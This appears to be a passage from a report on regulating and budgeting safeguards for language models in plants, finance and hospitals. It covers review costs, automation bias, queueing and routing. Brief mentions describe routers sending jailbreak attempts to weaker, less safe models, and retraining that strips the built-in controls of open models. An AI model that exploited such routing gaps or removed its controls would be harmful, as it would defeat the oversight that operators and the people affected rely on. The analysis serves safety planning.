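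A plant can therefore use a language model as long as something else guarantees safety. The slow supervisor that Du and Chan propose, with a conventional controller and a safety filter beneath it, fits the agencies' advice fairly well if a person can intervene. The technician's assistant also fits if the technician checks the manual before acting. A model that decides whether to trip an overspeeding turbine would not fit.

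### Finance

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

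A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a simple statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not a language model that drafts the reasons for refusing a loan. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to the excluded systems. The agencies plan to request information on how banks use such AI. Until they act on the answers, each bank has to decide for itself what controls its language models need.

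If the guidance did cover them, a bank could validate an opaque model without explaining it. Banks are expected to check that a model is conceptually sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Where a theoretical review isn't practical, the suggested alternatives include interpretability measures and comparison with other models. The guidance also calls for independent experts with enough standing in the bank to force changes, and the same principles apply to models from vendors that withhold their code and data.

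The UK's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, has been in force since May 2024. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live expectation "with enforcement bite", though SS1/23 contains no rules specific to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, also relies on existing rules. It published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (October 2026) and updated them on 1 December.

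UK regulators added two documents in November. One of them, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, gives its expectations for AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) adds that the obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers, so a firm can't blame its agent.

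A few days earlier, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, had published practices on cybersecurity. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes them as non-binding. The regulators warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it, so firms need to install patches sooner. Faster patching may conflict with the need to retest a language model after every change, including a patch to the software that runs it. For urgent patches, a firm could run a short set of critical tests first and the full set afterwards.

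Firms also have to answer for systems they can't inspect. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure covers AI in general, not only language models.

Regulators in both countries therefore hold the firm responsible for control and accountability, and leave the explanation method and the cost to the firm. A firm can meet these expectations with a current language model when the model drafts text for an employee to check. If the model is an agent that moves money, most of the control would have to come from permissions and spending limits in ordinary software.

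### How the sectors compare

| Sector | Main document and status | What it requires or expects | What it leaves to the operator | Could a current language model comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors, EU | AI Act, binding; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs, information for users, human oversight, appropriate accuracy | Method of explanation, error rate, cost | Probably, though the standards are late |
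| Medicine, US | Binding law, with non-binding FDA guidance of January 2026 | A basis that a professional can review, or device regulation | Type of model, cost | Yes for unhurried summaries; doubtful for emergencies |
| Aviation, EU | EASA drafts of November 2025 and June 2026 | Evidence in proportion to risk, explanation suited to the context | Cost, if safety doesn't fall | As a tool whose output people verify |
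| Industry, seven countries | CISA and partners, voluntary, December 2025 | Logs, human control, a fallback, acceptable delay | Explanation tools | Outside safety decisions |
| Banking, US | Federal Reserve guidance, not enforceable, April 2026 | Nothing specific to generative AI | Nearly everything, within general duties | No specific test to meet |
| Finance, UK | Existing rules, with FCA expectations of November 2026 | Accountable managers, authorisation where needed | Explanation, cost | Yes for drafting; agents need outside limits |

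Most of the technology for logging, monitoring and limiting a model already exists. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms have a version in commercial use, but rates only whether the technology is available, not whether it gives a regulator enough assurance. Open models are harder to control because anyone who can retrain them can remove their built-in controls, though controls in the surrounding platform can survive. A regulator who wants dependable control should therefore care more about permissions and range checks than about a model's trained refusals.

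### Should the law require an explanation?

Some firms argue that regulators should judge AI by its tested performance. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), several participants said that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They also doubted that keeping a human in the loop would remain workable as AI agents spread. The firms have an interest in this debate because they would have to comply with any requirement to explain their models, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

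Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. A law that required a known mechanism would have denied patients an effective treatment. Requiring interpretability can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Kenny and Shah's tests. And a requirement to explain may produce only plausible stories, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. A doctor who trusted such a story might check less carefully than one who had no explanation.

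The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill stays the same after its trial, while test results for a language model become less reliable whenever the model, its prompt or its patients change. Tests of a practical size also can't establish very low failure rates. If a summariser misses an allergy, its test score falls slightly, but an explanation of the error lets the hospital identify which other patients are at risk.

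Much of this dispute arises because "explanation" has two meanings. It can mean the evidence that an answer is right, such as the page of the manual that gives the torque value, or an account of what caused the model to write the answer. Language models can already supply the evidence, although doing so takes some extra tokens and a reader's time. Nobody can give a full causal account of a large model's output.

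FDA and EASA both set requirements according to whether people can check the software's output. If a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, FDA may not regulate the software as a device. If they can't, the developer may have to show that it performs safely. EASA would require no qualification for a tool whose output someone independently verifies, and more evidence for one that people rely on unchecked. Developers would thus either give users evidence to check or show that the software performs well in tests, depending on whether anyone has the time and skill to check. This seems better than requiring explanations everywhere or nowhere, but it depends on people actually checking, which regulators would be unwise to assume.

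Decisions about a person's rights are the main exception. US credit law entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons, and Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know the reasons that decided it. A language model asked to justify a refusal might produce reasons that are sensible and true of the applicant but had no effect on the outcome. Credit applications are mostly tables of meaningful figures, and Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models is strongest for this kind of data. A bank could use such a model to make the decision and a language model only to put the reasons into a readable letter.

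## How can an operator divide a fixed budget among the three goals?

Regulators mostly let the operator decide how much to spend on checks, explanations and speed. One way to decide is to set limits that the system has to meet, then choose the cheapest design that meets them all. For a hospital group whose model drafts 10,000 notes a day, the problem might be to minimise the daily running cost, subject to these limits:

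- at most 20 wrong notes a day reach patients' records;
- the average note waits no more than 30 minutes;
- at most one note in 10,000 lacks a stored log and links to its sources.

The last limit covers interpretability, because nobody can find out why a note was wrong if the log is missing.

### Why a weighted score is risky

The operator could instead combine everything into one score by putting a price on each error. Suppose an unchecked system costs $1,800 a day and lets 100 wrong notes through, while a checked one costs $5,300 and lets 19 through. At $40 per wrong note, the unchecked system's total is 1,800 + 40 × 100 = $5,800 and the checked system's is 5,300 + 40 × 19 = $6,060, so the unchecked system has the lower total despite its 81 extra errors. At $50 per wrong note, the checked system would have the lower total. If the operator set a limit of 20 wrong notes a day, the unchecked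 system would be ruled out regardless of its savings.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows how much the savings from human review depend on the cost of a missed case. In its environmental case study, sending doubtful cases to a person cost slightly more than full automation when a missed case cost 5 units, but 78.4% less when a missed case cost 100 units.

Some price per error would lead to the same choice as the limit, but the operator can't know that price in advance, and it changes with wages and model prices. A weighted score also ranks one design first even if every design is dangerous. With a limit, the operator may find that no design meets the constraints, in which case it shouldn't deploy the system. However, a limit gives no credit for cutting wrong notes from 20 to 5, so the operator should also work out what a stricter limit would cost.

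### How much review a target needs

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, look for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. An AI agent completes every case, and a person reviews those where its stated confidence is below a threshold. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those cases, and a_h is the accuracy of the reviewed ones.

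The study tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its confidence better predicted its errors. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856, or 85.6%. This is well above 76% because the method aims five points above the target and then allows for chance variation.

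The reviewers' 90% accuracy is an assumption, since no human reviewers took part. The cases accepted without review were always less than 90% accurate, so no threshold could raise the whole system above 90%. A hospital that wanted 99% accuracy would need better reviewers or a better model, no matter how many hours of review it paid for.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Operators already depend heavily on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. In experiments, reviewers have often done much worse than the 90% that Chatrath and colleagues assumed.

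Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop was probably larger on the three with faulty advice.

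Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers who rarely see an error might be even less alert.

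Review can also make results worse if the reviewer is less accurate than the model on those cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who consulted a language model were more accurate than the model alone. An operator therefore has to measure reviewers' accuracy on the flagged cases, which are usually harder than average.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. This supports linking each sentence of a summary to its source note, because a doctor can check one sentence in seconds. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but here the doctor would have to write the summary first, which would make the model unnecessary.

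*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as the first of five ranked possibilities. Seeing step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone, and by 7.2 points compared with seeing the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

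Some of that gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time in both groups, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them spot mistakes. They followed such advice 80% of the time when it came with a ranked list. GPT-4 was wrong in only a few of the 20 cases, so these comparisons are rough.

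Telling users which answers to check may work better than explaining the answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice with planted errors in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The ratings require extra computation for each case but take very little of the doctor's time.

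### What volume and time pressure do

AI can increase the amount of work to review faster than an organisation can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where code changes grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company kept up by letting work bypass human review. The share of changes it accepted hardly moved, but this is weak evidence about quality because the checks had also changed.

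Hospitals can also create unnecessary review work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

Delay rises steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and notes that arrive at random, the average wait before review begins is

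time per note × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy).

If each note takes three minutes to review, a note waits 12 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that reviewers with a long queue will let more drafts of moderate risk through unread, even when risky drafts have become more common.

Repetition also wears reviewers down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. In a test described by the blog Hyrax, people stopped only 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 requests. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic check is better. The same users rejected 39% of the plans they saw,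 so people may review well when they face a few important decisions.

Evidence on time pressure is less direct. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors' accuracy on exam questions fell from 73.2% to 49.6% under a time limit. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people followed an automated system more often when rushed. They didn't accept significantly more of its errors, but the system made too few errors to rule out an increase.

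An operator could send human reviewers fewer cases as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to do this within a fixed limit on human work. It was more accurate than earlier methods that handed over the same share of cases. The reviewers were simulated, so the gain for real staff depends on how closely their fatigue follows the assumed curve.

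### A worked budget

The figures in this example are illustrative. Of the hospital group's 10,000 notes a day, 1%, or 100, are wrong. A second model checks every note and flags 90 of the wrong ones and 5% of the 9,900 good ones, or 495. Reviewers receive 585 notes a day, which take about 29 hours to review at three minutes each. The checker misses 10 wrong notes, which get through even if reviewers catch every error in the notes they receive.

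If each note costs 17.6 cents to write, as the earlier summary did, the model costs $1,760 a day. The checker adds about $75 if it is the same model and the provider has cached the patient's record. At $120 an hour, the reviewers cost $3,510, about two-thirds of the total.

Lowering the checker's threshold catches more wrong notes but flags more good ones. The last three columns show how many wrong notes get through if reviewers recognise all of the wrong notes they receive, 90% of them, or a third, which is about the share Biro and colleagues found.

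| Wrong notes flagged | Good notes flagged | Notes to review | Hours | Through, perfect reviewers | Through, 90% | Through, one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 278 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 73 |
| 90% | 5% | 585 | 29 | 10 | 19 | 70 |
| 95% | 10% | 1,085 | 54 | 5 | 15 | 68 |
| 98% | 20% | 2,078 | 104 | 2 | 12 | 67 |
| 100% (people review everything) | 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 10 | 67 |

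The number that gets through is

wrong notes × (1 − checker's catch rate × reviewers' catch rate),

so a one-point improvement is worth more in whichever catch rate is lower. If reviewers catch a third, raising the checker's rate from 90% to 95% takes 25 more hours and stops fewer than two more errors. Doubling the time per note takes 29 more hours, and would stop more errors for the money if it raised the reviewers' rate by just three points. If reviewers already catch 90%, the extra time would have to raise their rate to about 96% to be worth as much as the lower threshold.

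Reducing false flags is a better use of the budget than either. A checker that still catches 90% but flags only 2% of good notes would send 288 notes to review, saving 15 hours, or about $1,780, a day. Even if the checker cost ten times as much to run, the group would still save money. Alternatively, the group could keep the 29 hours of review and spend six minutes on each flagged note.

A better drafting model could help most. If only 10 notes in 10,000 were wrong, the group would meet its limit of 20 without any review. But the checker would still flag about 500 good notes a day, so a group that kept reviewing would save only four hours. Only 9 of the 509 flagged notes would contain an error, and reviewers might soon approve them out of habit.

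If the group uses the original model and the reviewers catch a third of errors, no threshold meets the limit. The group would have to improve the drafts or the reviewing before deploying the system.

### Sorting work by stakes

Setting a separate limit on wrong notes for each level of harm makes more sense than limiting only the total, which counts a misspelt street name the same as a missing allergy. It also makes sense to spend most on the steps where an error would do the most damage.

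| Stakes | Hospital example | Method | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Copying the allergy list | Fixed rules or ordinary software | Approves any change to the rules |
| Middle | Summarising the patient's history | Large model with source links and a checker | Reviews flagged notes |
| Routine | Sorting old letters by subject | Small model | Checks a sample each month |

Ordinary software suits the critical step because engineers can read it, test it thoroughly and run it for almost nothing. A classifier built on human-defined features could also work, if the limit allows a loss like the seven points Kenny and Shah measured. A monthly sample costs little, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who review only overall performance discover harm to individuals late.

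Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 notes list drugs and doses, and 1% of them are wrong, the same rate as in the other notes. The group uses the 98% setting for these notes and the 80% setting for the other 8,000. Reviewers receive 638 notes and need 32 hours to check them, three hours more than before. The checker now misses 16.4 wrong notes a day instead of 10, but only 0.4 of them concern drugs, down from 2. The result would be worse on a score that counted all errors equally.

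People already sort their work this way when they have time. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), one team banned AI from designing its experiment, the one stage where a mistake would have been unrecoverable. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also checked important outputs more carefully, but under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output. The operator should therefore set the levels in advance and have software apply them.

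### What routing between models adds

A router chooses which model handles each request. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost. Real routers fall well short of this. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 examples and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

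Routing also adds a new kind of error. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes tests in which routers judged requests by category and so sent jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models.

Suppose a router mistakes 5% of the 2,000 drug notes for routine ones. A small model then writes those 100 notes and gets five wrong, and the checker at its 80% setting misses one of the five. The 1,900 correctly routed notes produce only 0.38 missed errors, so most of the missed errors come from the router's mistakes. A fixed rule that sends every note containing a drug name to the large model would be safer, and an engineer can see exactly what it does.

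### When no reviewer can be reached

The technician's offline tablet can't send a doubtful answer to anyone, so the assistant can only answer or decline. If declined questions count as failures, the reliability formula becomes R = c × a. In the earlier example, declining 150 of 1,000 questions would lower R from 90% to 81%, even though it reduced wrong answers from 100 to 40.

The developer should therefore limit wrong answers directly and count each declined question as a delay. If looking up a value by hand takes five minutes, the 150 declined questions would take technicians 12.5 hours. That may be worthwhile to avoid 60 wrong values, but the assistant would be little use if it declined most questions.

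The hospital can add safety each day by paying for more review, but the tablet's developer has to spend the money before the technician leaves for the turbine. Limited memory and time restrict which safeguards the tablet can run, so sorting by stakes matters even more. The model can find the right page, but ordinary software should display it exactly as printed, so that the technician reads the torque value from the manual itself. This uses almost no memory and reduces the check to a few seconds of reading, though the technician still has to notice if the page is for a different bolt.

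The tablet can store text logs and upload them when it reconnects, which would satisfy a limit on missing records. Reviewers could then find wrong answers and warn other technicians, but they would be too late for any bolt someone had already tightened.
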